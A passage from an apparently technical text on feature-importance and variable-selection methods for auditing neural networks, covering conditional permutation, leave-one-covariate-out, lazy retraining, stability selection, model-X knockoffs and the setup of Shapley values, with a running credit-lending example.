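In the rerun of Hooker and Mentch's test, both versions brought the network's scores close to the conditional value of 0.0332. That test draws its features from a Gaussian copula, which is close to ideal for these methods. The results on real data were less clear. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a network with two layers of seven neurons on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. All three methods ranked access to highways and the property tax rate highest. The unrestricted score for highway access was about four times the score from residuals on the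 normal scale and about three times the score from knockoffs. Yet the paper also concludes that extrapolation had little effect on this network. Both findings can be true if the scores drop mostly because the restricted methods measure something different, for instance because tax rates and highway access largely predict each other.

A linear regression with interaction terms, trained on the same data, gives an example of serious extrapolation. Freely shuffling a zoning variable raised its squared error by about 220. If a perfect model used a single feature, shuffling that feature would raise its squared error by at most about 169, twice the house-price variance of 84. Plots of the regression's predictions before and after shuffling also showed a long tail of extreme values. An auditor can compare the error increase with twice the variance and plot the predictions without knowing the true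 function.

Restricting the permutation reduced the zoning score to 0.72 with residuals on the normal scale, but only to 54 with knockoffs. The two methods estimate the same quantity in the paper's theory, so a 75-fold difference means that the theory's assumptions do not hold here. An auditor who had run only one method would not have noticed this.

The software package xplainfi offers other ways to draw the new values. In the table, all the methods except the first are conditional.

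| Method | How it replaces rent | What it assumes about the features |
|---|---|---|
| Free permutation | Any applicant's rent | Every combination of values occurs |
| Permutation within cells | The rent of an applicant in the same cell | Rent is nearly independent of the other features within a cell |
| Residual permutation | Predicted rent plus another applicant's error | Errors have the same distribution for all applicants |
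| Residuals on the normal scale | As above, after converting ranks | A Gaussian copula |
| Normal sampler | A draw from a fitted multivariate normal distribution | All features are continuous and jointly normal |
| Tree-based samplers | A draw from a distribution that trees have learned | No fixed shape, but enough data to learn it |

An auditor can choose which other features to condition on. *Relative feature importance* draws the new value given a chosen set of features, so the lender's auditor could hold the district fixed and ignore the rest. This avoids absurd rents with less work than a full conditional model, but the score is specific to the chosen set, so the auditor has to name that set in the report.

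Another method stays near the data without removing a feature's importance through conditioning. Borgonovo and colleagues move a feature only between the edges of a narrow interval around its real value and average the squared slope of the output. In the simulation, this index gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, despite the correlation. Like any measure based on slope, it can miss a jump in the output farther from the real value.

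### Images and text

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. Scoring each one with ten shuffles over 1,000 test images would take about 500 million runs of the network, and nearly all the scores would be close to zero. Suppose the 256 pixels in a patch of sky are practically identical and the network gives them equal weight. Shuffling one pixel then raises the loss by 1/65,536 as much as shuffling the whole patch, by the calculation for redundant copies in a linear model. The same happens in other data with many overlapping features. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites a study of gene activity in prostate cancer, where scores could be low because different combinations of genes gave the same prediction.

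Features that nearly duplicate each other still score almost zero under conditional permutation, so it does not solve this problem. The computation it requires also grows with the square of the number of features, which rules out scoring pixels one at a time. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* proposes scoring groups of features as future work.

The auditor therefore has to choose larger units, such as patches or objects in an image and sentences or named fields in a document. To shuffle a group of pixels, the auditor copies all of its values from the same donor image, so they still fit together. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the photograph has 196 features, and the audit takes about two million runs. The choice of patches affects the scores, as the choice of columns did for rent and postcode.

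Token positions are also a poor unit to permute in text. The 37th token might be a verb in one document and part of a date in the next, so shuffling that position across documents mostly produces broken sentences. A field that means the same thing in every document, such as the stated purpose of a loan, is easier to permute.

A transplanted patch still leaves visible seams, and a transplanted sentence may contradict the one after it. To get a plausible replacement, the auditor in practice needs a generative image model or a language model to predict what could have been there. These models are large and make their own mistakes. They may leave faint artefacts that the audited network reacts to, or write a sentence that removes one cue and introduces another. They may also restore what the auditor wanted to remove, for instance by painting a boat back onto a lake because the rest of the picture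 shows a harbour. A score near zero is then correct as a conditional score, since the harbour already implies the boat, but it does not show that the network ignores boats.

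## Training again without the feature

Jing Lei and colleagues introduced leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) in 2018. The network's owner, such as a lender, trains a second network without the feature, so the auditor doesn't need a rule for generating plausible replacements like rents or patches of sky.

### The quantity and its estimate

Write μ(X) for the average outcome among applicants with features X, and μ₋ⱼ(X) for the average among applicants who match on every feature except the j-th. With squared loss, Verdinelli and Wasserman define LOCO in two equivalent ways:

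ψⱼ = E[(μ(X) − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

The first form is the average squared gap between the best predictions with and without the feature. The second is the rise in average squared error when the feature is removed. They are equal because Y − μ(X) averages zero among applicants with the same features, so the cross term disappears. Dividing ψⱼ by the variance of the outcome gives the drop in the share of variance explained. If all the columns explain 20 per cent of the variance in default, and all but postcode explain 18.5 per cent, the LOCO of postcode is 1.5 per cent of that variance.

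Nobody knows μ or μ₋ⱼ, so the auditor estimates both with trained networks. Brian Williamson and colleagues developed a general framework for doing this, which also allows other measures of accuracy, such as logarithmic loss. One version, called cross-fitting, works as follows:

1. Split the loans into, say, five blocks.
2. Set one block aside. Train a network on the other four with every column, and a second network without postcode.
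3. For each loan in the block set aside, record how much the loss rises without postcode. With squared loss, the squared gap between the two predictions also works.
4. Do the same for the other blocks and average over all n loans.
5. Report the average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the recorded values.

Another method, HulC, does not need s. For a 95 per cent interval, the auditor splits the loans into six blocks, calculates a separate LOCO score in each, and takes the lowest and highest scores as the ends. The interval misses the true value only if all six scores fall on the same side of it, which happens one time in 32 if each score is equally likely to fall above or below.

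Both intervals assume that the networks approach μ quickly as the data grow. The condition in Verdinelli and Wasserman is roughly that μ has more derivatives than half the number of features, which means more than 13 for a table with 27 columns. If μ is less smooth, an interval is for the average estimate the lender would get by repeating the whole exercise, and that average may differ from the true LOCO.

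### When the true importance is zero

The interval in step 5 fails when postcode adds nothing, which is often the case an auditor most wants to detect. Both networks then estimate the same function. As the training data grow, their predictions converge, the recorded values shrink towards zero, and s shrinks with them. The estimate's error is then of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, and its distribution is typically a combination of chi-squared variables instead of a normal curve. The remaining score comes from the two networks' fitting errors, which the interval formula does not account for. If the auditor averages squared gaps, the score is positive whenever the two networks differ at all, so a very narrow interval can exclude zero for an irrelevant column.

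Verdinelli and Wasserman know of three remedies. Williamson and colleagues measure the accuracy of the two models on separate halves of the data, so the sampling noise no longer cancels and the normal approximation holds. Dai, Shen and Pan add random noise to the estimate and choose its size by repeatedly permuting the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the interval on each side by the standard deviation of the outcome divided by √n. They call all three remedies ad hoc and consider it an unsolved problem to find an interval that is valid everywhere and still short near zero.

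The remedies make small effects hard to detect. If 10 per cent of borrowers default, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09. With 10,000 loans, the third remedy widens the interval by 0.003 on each side, or 3.3 per cent of the variance, so it would hide the 1.5 per cent that postcode contributes in the example above. With a million loans, the widening falls to 0.33 per cent. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, report that refitting on independent data, as Williamson and colleagues propose, also loses substantial power in practice. An auditor who finds an interval that includes zero should therefore report its upper end, because the feature could still account for several per cent of the variance.

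### Correlation distortion

A feature's LOCO score shrinks when the model can use correlated features in its place. Dividing the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain corrects this distortion in a linear model, but not in general.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, proposed a different correction. They ask what LOCO would have been if the feature, W, were independent of the other features, Z, while the outcome depended on both in the same way as before. The answer, divided by the variance of W, is the *decorrelated LOCO*:

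ψ = ∬ (μ(w, z) − μ₀(z))² p(w) p(z) dw dz / Var(W)

Here μ₀(z) is the average of μ(w, z) over the marginal distribution of W. In a linear model, ψ equals β² at every correlation.

To estimate the decorrelated score, the analyst combines each applicant's rent with every other applicant's remaining columns, which creates the same impossible applicants as free shuffling. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated an outcome of 5W plus noise, with a second feature equal to 3W² plus noise. The real data lie along a parabola, but most of the combinations lie far from it, and the decorrelated score came out much too small. Errors in the fitted model also affect this score more than they affect LOCO. A typical prediction error of 0.1 biases the decorrelated score by on the order of 0.1, but biases LOCO by on the order of 0.01, because LOCO's bias depends on the error squared. A correction exists, but it requires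 an estimate of the features' joint density, which is least accurate when the correlation is strong.

Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a "Faustian bargain" and recommend LOCO divided by the unexplained variance as the simplest and most reliable choice. In simulations in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, however, that version still shrank when a feature had a correlation of 0.8 with another, while the decorrelated version did not. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) questions whether a score should always ignore correlation, because the answer depends on what the user wants importance to mean.

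Some statisticians have argued that Shapley values solve the problem, because two collinear features share the credit instead of both scoring zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree. With accuracy as the quantity to be shared, a Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores from smaller models, and the features in those models are still correlated. Averaging can shrink the score of an important feature, as it did with the 100 copies. It can also inflate the score of a feature with no effect of its own. Suppose the outcome is the sum of nine identical features, each with variance 1, and a tenth copy has a coefficient of zero. In one order out of ten the tenth copy comes first and explains the whole variance of 81, so its Shapley value is 8.1, while its LOCO is 0. (The paper's table of cases implies 100, more than the total to be shared, but its general formula gives 8.1.)

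An auditor can learn more by removing correlated features together. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the feature most correlated with it, recalculating LOCO for the pair, and continuing until the group contains every column. The true score never falls as the group grows. If it is near zero for rent alone and jumps when postcode is added, the two columns carry a signal that either can supply alone.

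### The deployed network may differ

LOCO describes what the data and the training procedure support. It may not describe the network the lender is using, because it relies on a second network trained without the feature.

In the lending example, suppose each past applicant's rent equals the rent level of her district. The true loss, in hundreds of pounds, is 5 − 2 × income + rent plus noise, with features in standard deviations from their averages. The deployed model predicts 5 − 2 × income + 0.5 × rent + 0.5 × district rent level, and gets the district's level from the postcode. Shuffling postcode alone raises its squared error by 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. If the lender retrains without postcode, the coefficient on rent rises to 1 and the prediction for every past applicant stays the same, so the LOCO of postcode is zero.

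Then someone applies who rents a cheap room in an expensive district. Her rent is one standard deviation below average, and her district's level is two above. For these two features, the deployed model adds £50 to her predicted loss, while the model retrained without postcode would subtract £100, so her postcode has raised the prediction by £150. An auditor could correctly write that the lender can drop postcode without losing accuracy on applicants like its past ones, but not that the deployed model does not rely on postcode.

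Conversely, postcode can have a high LOCO even though the deployed network ignores it. This can happen if the deployed network's training stopped before it learned to use postcode, but fresh runs do learn to use it. A LOCO of zero also doesn't show that a column is harmless. The two models in the example make identical predictions for all past applicants, so any disparity between ethnic groups in those predictions would remain after postcode was removed.

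De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, prefer retraining because they want to learn about the process that generated the data. They describe a bank whose accurate model refuses a customer because of a credit score when the true cause is income, and argue that the difference doesn't matter to the bank. An auditor who has to explain the refusal does need to know the true cause. They also warn that a model may not use race because other variables stand in for it, so attribution scores for that model suggest no racial bias even though the data contain it.

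The training procedure also affects the score. In a simulation with 21 correlated features, Verdinelli and Wasserman found that standard random forests underestimated LOCO, and by more as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression and then a forest to its residuals removed most of the error. An auditor who uses a smaller network or a shorter training run to save money may therefore get a different score than the lender's own procedure would give.

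### Cost and random seeds

LOCO requires the training data, the training code, and at least one more training run for each feature. A table with 27 columns needs 28 runs, or 140 with five-fold cross-fitting.

Random variation increases the number of training runs needed. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds start from different weights and see the data in a different order, so their losses differ slightly. Suppose the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.001, and removing postcode raises it by 0.0005 on average. The difference in loss between one run with postcode and one without has a standard deviation of 0.0014, nearly three times the effect. To reduce that to 0.00025, the auditor needs to average 32 runs on each side, or 896 runs for all 27 columns. The runs with postcode should also be new, because the lender may have deployed the best of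 several networks, which would make a single retrained network look worse. This variation in loss is separate from how much equally accurate networks differ in the columns they use.

Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, avoid a separate training run for each feature. They train 2,000 small random forests, each on a random fifth of the rows and a random fifth of the columns. They score a column by comparing the average result of the forests that lack it with the average of all the forests, for both accuracy and a measure of bias. On an income dataset with gender as the protected attribute, the column recording whether someone is a husband contributed most to bias. However, each forest also lacks about 80 per cent of the other columns, so a near-copy of the scored column is usually missing too. The score is therefore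 closer to an average over small models than to LOCO, and it describes the collection of forests rather than a single deployed network.

### Replacing retraining with a linear update

Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, start from the trained network and estimate how its weights would change without the feature. Their method, LazyVI, has four steps:

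1. Set rent to its mean in every training row and record the errors that the network now makes.
2. For each row, calculate the gradient of the output with respect to every weight, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the prediction.
3. Use ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict the errors from the gradients. The coefficients are the changes to the weights.
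4. Apply the changes and measure the loss on held-out loans, with rent still at its mean.

Since rent is constant, the updated network can't get any information from it. In symbols, the change in weights is the ω that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ − h(Xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) − ω·∇h(Xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)]² + λ‖ω‖²

where h is the original network, Xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is row i with feature j at its mean, and λ sets the penalty. The method assumes that the retrained weights would lie close to the original ones, so that the output changes almost in proportion to the weights. The theory also needs a wide network and a large penalty. When Gao and colleagues linearised around random weights instead of trained ones, the estimates were much less accurate and more variable.

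Most of their experiments use a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. On 100 simulated classification datasets of 1,000 rows, LazyVI and full retraining both produced intervals with the intended coverage, but LazyVI took 0.6 seconds on average and retraining took 7.5. With 100 features, LazyVI came closer to the retrained scores than mean ablation, linear regression or a random forest did. They also predicted winter rainfall in the south-western United States from ten indices of ocean temperature, some of them nearly collinear. Mean ablation gave two of the El Niño indices far higher scores than retraining did, while LazyVI's scores were close to those from retraining. In another test, they used a grid of 220 ocean temperatures, removed features in order of importance and retrained the network. LazyVI took 1.8 seconds on this grid and retraining took 3.2.

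These speeds don't carry over directly to large networks. For 10,000 loans and a network with 100 million weights, step 2 produces a trillion numbers, or four terabytes at four bytes each. The auditor can store a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of similarities between gradients instead, but has to recalculate it for every feature.

Gao and colleagues also tried continuing ordinary training from the original weights and stopping early. On images of handwritten digits, a single step gave nearly the same accuracy as retraining a convolutional network and was five times faster. This method would be easier to apply to a large network, but it has no theoretical guarantee. The test was also easy, because the retrained network stayed accurate until about 75 per cent of the pixels were removed.

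*Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) extends LazyVI to yes/no outcomes such as default by replacing the ridge regression with a penalised logistic regression. Gao and colleagues prove only that the approximation error is at most of order 1/√n, the same order as the sampling error, so it may not be negligible in a confidence interval. Singh and colleagues prove that it shrinks faster than 1/√n if the number of weights grows more slowly than √n/log n. This condition sets no exact limit for a given dataset, but with 100 million rows √n/log n is only about 540. Their simulations use 5,000 rows and a network with about 3,000 weights.

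Their test for an irrelevant feature also has the problem at zero importance. It divides the score by a standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution, but the theorem's variance is zero when the feature adds nothing. Their simulations measure how often the test wrongly selects one irrelevant feature among ten independent ones. The simulations therefore do not cover correlated columns like those in a credit table.

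## Selecting features with a bound on false discoveries

An attribution ranks features, but it doesn't show where in the ranking the irrelevant ones begin. With thousands of features, some irrelevant ones score highly by chance. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, demonstrate this with data on a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples to predict vitamin B2 production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which made the other 4,082 irrelevant. They ran the *lasso*, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. With the penalty chosen by cross-validation, the lasso kept 14 of the shuffled genes. Testing each gene separately at the 5 per cent level would give about 204 false positives on average.

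Two families of methods set the cut-off to keep mistakes below a limit on average. Stability selection limits the expected number of irrelevant features on the list. Knockoffs limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant. An auditor who lists 40 columns at a rate of 10 per cent can expect at most about four of them to be wrong. Neither limit covers relevant features that the method misses, so studies also report *power*, the share of relevant features that the method selects. In most of this work, a feature is irrelevant if it adds no information beyond the other features, so the result, like LOCO's, may not describe a deployed network.

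### Stability selection

The method can be used with any procedure that picks features, such as the lasso:

1. Draw half of the rows at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selector on that half and record which features it keeps.
3. Repeat about 100 times.
4. Keep every feature that the selector chose in at least a fraction π of the halves.

In the gene data, at least four of the six real genes then stood out clearly from the shuffled ones. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann also added randomness to the lasso itself, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

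Let p be the number of features, q the average number that the selector keeps per half, and V the number of irrelevant features on the final list. For π above 1/2, Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 10,000 features, a selector that keeps 50 of them and a threshold of 0.8, the bound is 2,500/6,000, or 0.42 expected false selections. The bound grows with the square of q, the number of features the selector keeps, so keeping 100 raises it to 1.67.

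The reasoning is easiest to follow in the variant from *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011), which draws the halves in pairs with no rows in common. Under the theorem's assumptions, the selector picks an irrelevant feature on one half with probability at most q/p, here 0.005. The two halves are independent, so it picks the feature on both with probability at most 0.005², or 0.000025. A feature picked in 80 per cent of all halves must be picked in both halves of at least 60 per cent of the pairs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this happens for an irrelevant feature is at most 0.000025/0.6. Across 10,000 features, the expected number of false discoveries is therefore at most 0.42.

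The value q/p depends on the selector being no worse than random guessing. It also depends on a much stronger assumption, that the irrelevant features are *exchangeable*, meaning that the selector is equally likely to pick any of them. A table of loans violates this second assumption because the lasso will pick an irrelevant column that closely follows income far more often than a column unrelated to everything else. If the lasso picks that column in 85 per cent of the halves, it will be on the final list.

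Shah and Samworth need neither assumption, because their bound counts features that the selector rarely chooses, whether or not those features are relevant. If the selector keeps 50 of 1,000 features and the threshold is 0.6, some features with below-average selection probability will still get through. On average, their method lets through at most a quarter as many of these as a single run on half the data. This holds even with one pair of halves. But the column that follows income no longer counts as an error, because the selector chooses it often. Shah and Samworth accept this, since resampling can only show what the selector tends to choose. They also tighten the bound by assuming that, for each feature, the share of pairs in which both halves choose it has a distribution with a single peak. With 50 pairs, this lowers the 0.42 to about 0.21.

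The auditor could use a neural network as the selector, but would have to train about 100 of them. The lasso takes little compute, but it is linear, so it would miss two features that affect the outcome only through their product.

### Near-copies that split the vote

Suppose two columns are nearly identical records of rent, and rent is the best predictor of default. On each half-sample of the data, the lasso selects only the column that happens to fit slightly better, so each column is selected about half the time. At a threshold of 0.8, stability selection drops both, while a weaker predictor with no near-copy can still be selected.

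In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) prove that this happens for two slightly noisy measurements of the same hidden quantity. They also simulated 200 rows of data with ten such measurements, each having a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden quantity, along with ten weaker predictors and 80 irrelevant features. Any of the ten measurements would have been the best single choice for prediction, but many of the weaker predictors got more votes. For most sizes of the final list, stability selection predicted worse than the plain lasso.

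They address this by counting votes by cluster. A cluster gets a vote whenever the selector picks at least one of its members, so the two rent columns together would get nearly every vote. The auditor then reports that "rent, in one record or the other" predicts default, which describes the evidence more accurately. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) warns that the votes can still mislead if the analyst groups the wrong features, or if the features depend on each other in a way that simple correlations don't capture.

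### Model-X knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial copies of features that serve as negative controls. An auditor has no reason to select the rent column if it is no more useful to a model than its knockoff.

The knockoffs must have two properties. First, exchanging any set of features with its knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Second, the knockoffs must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real features carry, which is true whenever the analyst generates them without looking at the outcome. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018), in *Deep Knockoffs*, stress that the exchange property is stricter than it looks. If rent has a correlation of 0.9 with the district's rent level, then the knockoff of rent must have the same correlation with the real district level. A shuffled rent column fails because its correlation with the district level is about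 zero.

An exact copy of rent would satisfy the exchange property but would be useless as a control, so the analyst makes each knockoff as different from its original as the property allows. When features are strongly correlated, the property allows little difference, so near-copies are a problem for knockoffs too. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the usual construction gives each feature a correlation of 0.8 with its own knockoff. If the two features have a correlation of 0.99, each has a correlation of 0.98 with its knockoff, and a model can hardly distinguish the real column from the control.

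The selection itself has four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for each of the p features.
2. Train a model on all 2p columns, and calculate an importance Zⱼ for each feature and Z̃ⱼ for its knockoff.
3. Calculate the difference Wⱼ = |Zⱼ| − |Z̃ⱼ|.
4. Select the features with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold at which

(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ α

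Here α is the target false discovery rate. Since an irrelevant feature and its knockoff are interchangeable, its difference W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have W at or above t. If 40 features have W of at least 0.2 and three have W of −0.2 or less, the ratio at 0.2 is (1 + 3)/40, which just meets a 10 per cent target.

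The added 1 makes the guarantee exact, and statisticians call this version of the threshold *knockoff+*. The 1 also sets a minimum length for any non-empty list, because the numerator is never below 1. With a 10 per cent target, at least ten features must be above the threshold. If only six columns of a 27-column credit table are relevant, knockoff+ therefore selects either nothing or a list with at least four false entries. A 20 per cent target lowers the minimum to five. Generating several knockoffs per feature also lowers it. With five copies and a suitably modified threshold, the minimum at 10 per cent is two.

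The guarantee holds for any sample size and any relationship between the features and the outcome. The model in step 2 can be a lasso, a random forest or a neural network, as long as it treats real columns and knockoffs alike. A poor model reduces power but does not raise the false discovery rate. However, the analyst must know the joint distribution of the features, and Romano and colleagues say that the method's validity depends entirely on it.

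### Knockoffs with deep networks

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, found that an ordinary network given all 2p columns often selected almost nothing. They designed a different architecture in which each feature and its knockoff first enter their own small unit, which multiplies the feature by a weight z and the knockoff by a weight z̃, then adds the results. The two weights start out equal and compete during training. The p sums then go into a standard network with two hidden layers. A feature's importance is z times a number that combines all the later weights, and its knockoff's importance is z̃ times the same number.

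To get that number, Lu and colleagues multiply the later weight matrices together as if the network were linear. This can make the method miss a feature that the network uses. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding one hidden unit that responds to x and another that responds to −x, but the product of the weight matrices is then 1 − 1 = 0. Missing the feature would not increase the false discovery rate.

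Lu and colleagues' simulations do not test this case, because the outcome always rises or falls steadily with each relevant feature. They used 1,000 rows, between 50 and 3,000 normally distributed features with some correlation, and a target false discovery rate of 20 per cent. When the outcome was a weighted sum of 30 features plus noise, DeepPINK's false discovery rate was below 5 per cent and its power was at least 95 per cent, whatever the number of features. Its power was equally high when the outcome depended on the cube of a weighted sum of ten features. With 400 features, the ordinary network found none of the relevant ones in the cubic case. In the linear case it found 95 per cent of them, but its false discovery rate was 29 per cent, above the target. Lu and colleagues estimated the features' correlations from the data, so their knockoffs were only approximate.

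In *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) use a network without paired units. They train it repeatedly with an increasing penalty on the weights and record the penalty at which each weight becomes zero. Their one-layer filter scores a feature by adding up these penalties for its first-layer weights, and a multi-layer filter also accounts for the weights in later layers. A third method trains ten networks on the same data and keeps the features that at least half of them select.

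Liao and colleagues tested independent features, which makes the task much easier than in a credit table. Even so, the multi-layer filter exceeded its 10 per cent target for false discoveries in four of six designs with a yes/no outcome. Voting brought the rate to zero in all six, but no theorem explains why, and they report rates above the target in additional tests with skewed features. They also omit the added 1 from the threshold, which lets them select four of the five relevant features in a table of only ten features at a 10 per cent target. Each figure comes from ten runs. They also list a standard deviation of 0.88 for one false discovery rate, which is impossible for shares between 0 and 1, so the numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

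Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can select different features, a problem that voting addresses. Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, average the importance scores of many networks before applying the threshold. They simulated 1,000 rows with 500 features that share three hidden factors, and saved the scores after each of 300 rounds of training for 300 combinations of depth and penalty. The network with the lowest validation loss had a power of 53 per cent, although another saved network reached 61 per cent. Averaging the scores of the 500 networks with the lowest losses gave 56 per cent. Averaging those of 500 networks whose scores had an unusually strong statistical influence gave 60 per cent, and the false discovery rate stayed within the target.

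In the table, the number of relevant features is in brackets.

| Method | Features | Distribution | Target | False discovery rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (Lu and colleagues) | 50 (10) | Normal, correlated | 20% | 17% | 89% |
| Ordinary network | 3,000 (10) | Normal, correlated | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| DeepPINK | 50 (10) | Normal, correlated | 20% | 13% | 98% |
| DeepPINK | 3,000 (10) | Normal, correlated | 20% | 5% | 100% |
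| One-layer filter (Liao and colleagues) | 100 (10) | Normal, independent | 10% | 9% | 32% |
| Multi-layer filter | 100 (10) | Normal, independent | 10% | 14% | 66% |
| Multi-layer filter | 100 (33) | Chi-squared, independent | 10% | 22% | 11% |
| One-layer filter with voting | 100 (10) | Normal, independent | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Lowest-loss network (Gyawali and colleagues) | 500 (25) | Three shared factors | 20% | Within target | 53% |
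| Average of 500 influential networks | 500 (25) | Three shared factors | 20% | Within target | 60% |

On real data the benefit of averaging is harder to judge. Gyawali and colleagues used 7,596 protein measurements from 675 people to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. The lowest-loss network selected 46 proteins, and their two averaging methods selected 60 and 61. They count the longer lists as a gain in power, but that is correct only if the false discovery rate stayed below 20 per cent, which cannot be checked because nobody knows which proteins are relevant. Averaging every saved network, including the poor ones, selected only eight. An auditor should decide how to average before seeing the selections, because trying several schemes and reporting the longest list would void the guarantee.

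### Testing a network that is already trained

All these methods train new networks on real features and knockoffs together. Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain why the threshold is invalid if W is instead the rise in the deployed network's loss when rent is replaced with its knockoff. The threshold requires that the score for rent stay the same when another column is swapped with its knockoff. Here the score changes, so the signs of W for irrelevant features no longer behave like independent coin flips.

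Their own method, semi-knockoffs, works with any trained model and needs no separate test set. It uses residual permutation to draw two replacement rents for each applicant. The first is based on a prediction of rent from the other columns, and the second on a prediction that also uses whether the loan defaulted. If rent adds no information about default, knowing about the default does not help to predict rent, so the two replacements have the same distribution and the network's loss is equally likely to be higher with either one. If rent is relevant, the second replacement carries some of its link to default, and a network that has learned this link will tend to have a lower loss with that replacement. The auditor can apply a standard paired test to the two sets of losses, or combine the columns with the knockoff threshold.

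This is the most useful knockoff method for an audit, because it can select a column only if the network responds to that column. Selection is therefore evidence that the deployed network uses the column and that the column adds information. A negative result is ambiguous, because the network may not use the column or the column may add no information.

The proof assumes that the analyst knows the true average of each feature given the others, with and without the outcome. When the analyst estimates these averages instead, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two distributions of losses converge for irrelevant features, but their claim that the signs stay correct is partly conjecture. Their main simulations have 300 rows and 50 features. In one, they trained a neural network on data in which only one feature was relevant and another was a noisy copy of it. Semi-knockoffs averaged over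 five random draws had the highest power of the methods compared. Methods that set aside test data had less power, as expected with so few rows.

### When the knockoffs are wrong

Suppose only rent affects default, and the district's rent level is irrelevant but strongly correlated with rent. A model will often give the district level some weight because of this correlation. Shuffling removes the correlation, so if the analyst uses a shuffled column as the control, it gets almost no weight. The difference W for the district level is then usually positive, even though the column is irrelevant. In an extreme case, 20 relevant and 40 irrelevant columns could all have large positive values. The threshold formula would then estimate a false discovery rate of 1/60, or 1.7 per cent, when the actual proportion of false discoveries is two thirds.

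Most knockoff generators are better than shuffling. A common one treats the features as jointly normal, so the knockoffs match the real means and correlations. Romano and colleagues say this often works well in practice but cannot guarantee the bound on the false discovery rate in general. They train a neural network to produce knockoffs that also match more complicated patterns. The training loss measures how much the joint distribution changes when features are swapped with their knockoffs. An auditor can run a similar check on any generator by making the same kind of swaps and testing whether the swapped rows differ in distribution from the unswapped ones. A clear difference shows that the knockoffs are wrong, though a test on few rows may miss it.

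### Why the evidence comes from tables and genes

Geneticists have good models of how neighbouring genetic variants depend on each other. They can also improve those models with data from people whose disease status is unknown, because generating knockoffs doesn't require the outcome. The method also suits their goal, which is to find variants linked to a disease rather than to explain one particular network.

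Knockoffs are much harder to construct for text. A knockoff of a 500-word letter would be a second letter such that swapping any set of words between the two still left both looking like real letters. An unrelated letter would fail this test, while a nearly identical one would pass but give the auditor nothing to compare. Methods such as DeepPINK would also require the owner of a language model to retrain it with twice as many inputs.

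Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies knockoffs to the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, rather than to text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents a layer's activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 such numbers, generated knockoffs for them, and used a lasso-type classifier to find which ones predict whether a film review is positive. With a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the method selected 129 of the 512.

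The guarantee does not apply to this list, because the knockoffs come from a normal distribution and are almost never exactly zero. One of the selected features is zero on 95 per cent of the sentences, so counting zeros would distinguish it from its knockoff. Even with perfect knockoffs, the 10 per cent limit would apply to the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions. The share among these 129 features could be higher, although Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report it as at most 10 per cent. Like the film-review classifier trained on GPT-2's features, the test shows only which features predict the label, not whether the language model uses them, although the paper describes the selected features as genuine computational patterns.

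## Shapley values and linear surrogates for single predictions

An applicant refused by a lender wants to know what drove the network's prediction for her. Software usually answers this question by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs for inputs similar to hers, as in LIME, or by estimating Shapley values, as in SHAP.

### From a value function to a score

A *coalition* S is a set of features whose values are known. The *value function* v(S) is the network's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and a replacement rule supplies the rest. Suppose the network predicts a 30 per cent risk of default for the applicant and 10 per cent on average:

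| Features known | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Income | 14% |
| Rent | 12% |
| Postcode | 10% |
| Income and rent | 20% |
| Income and postcode | 16% |
| Rent and postcode | 14% |
| All three | 30% |

With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

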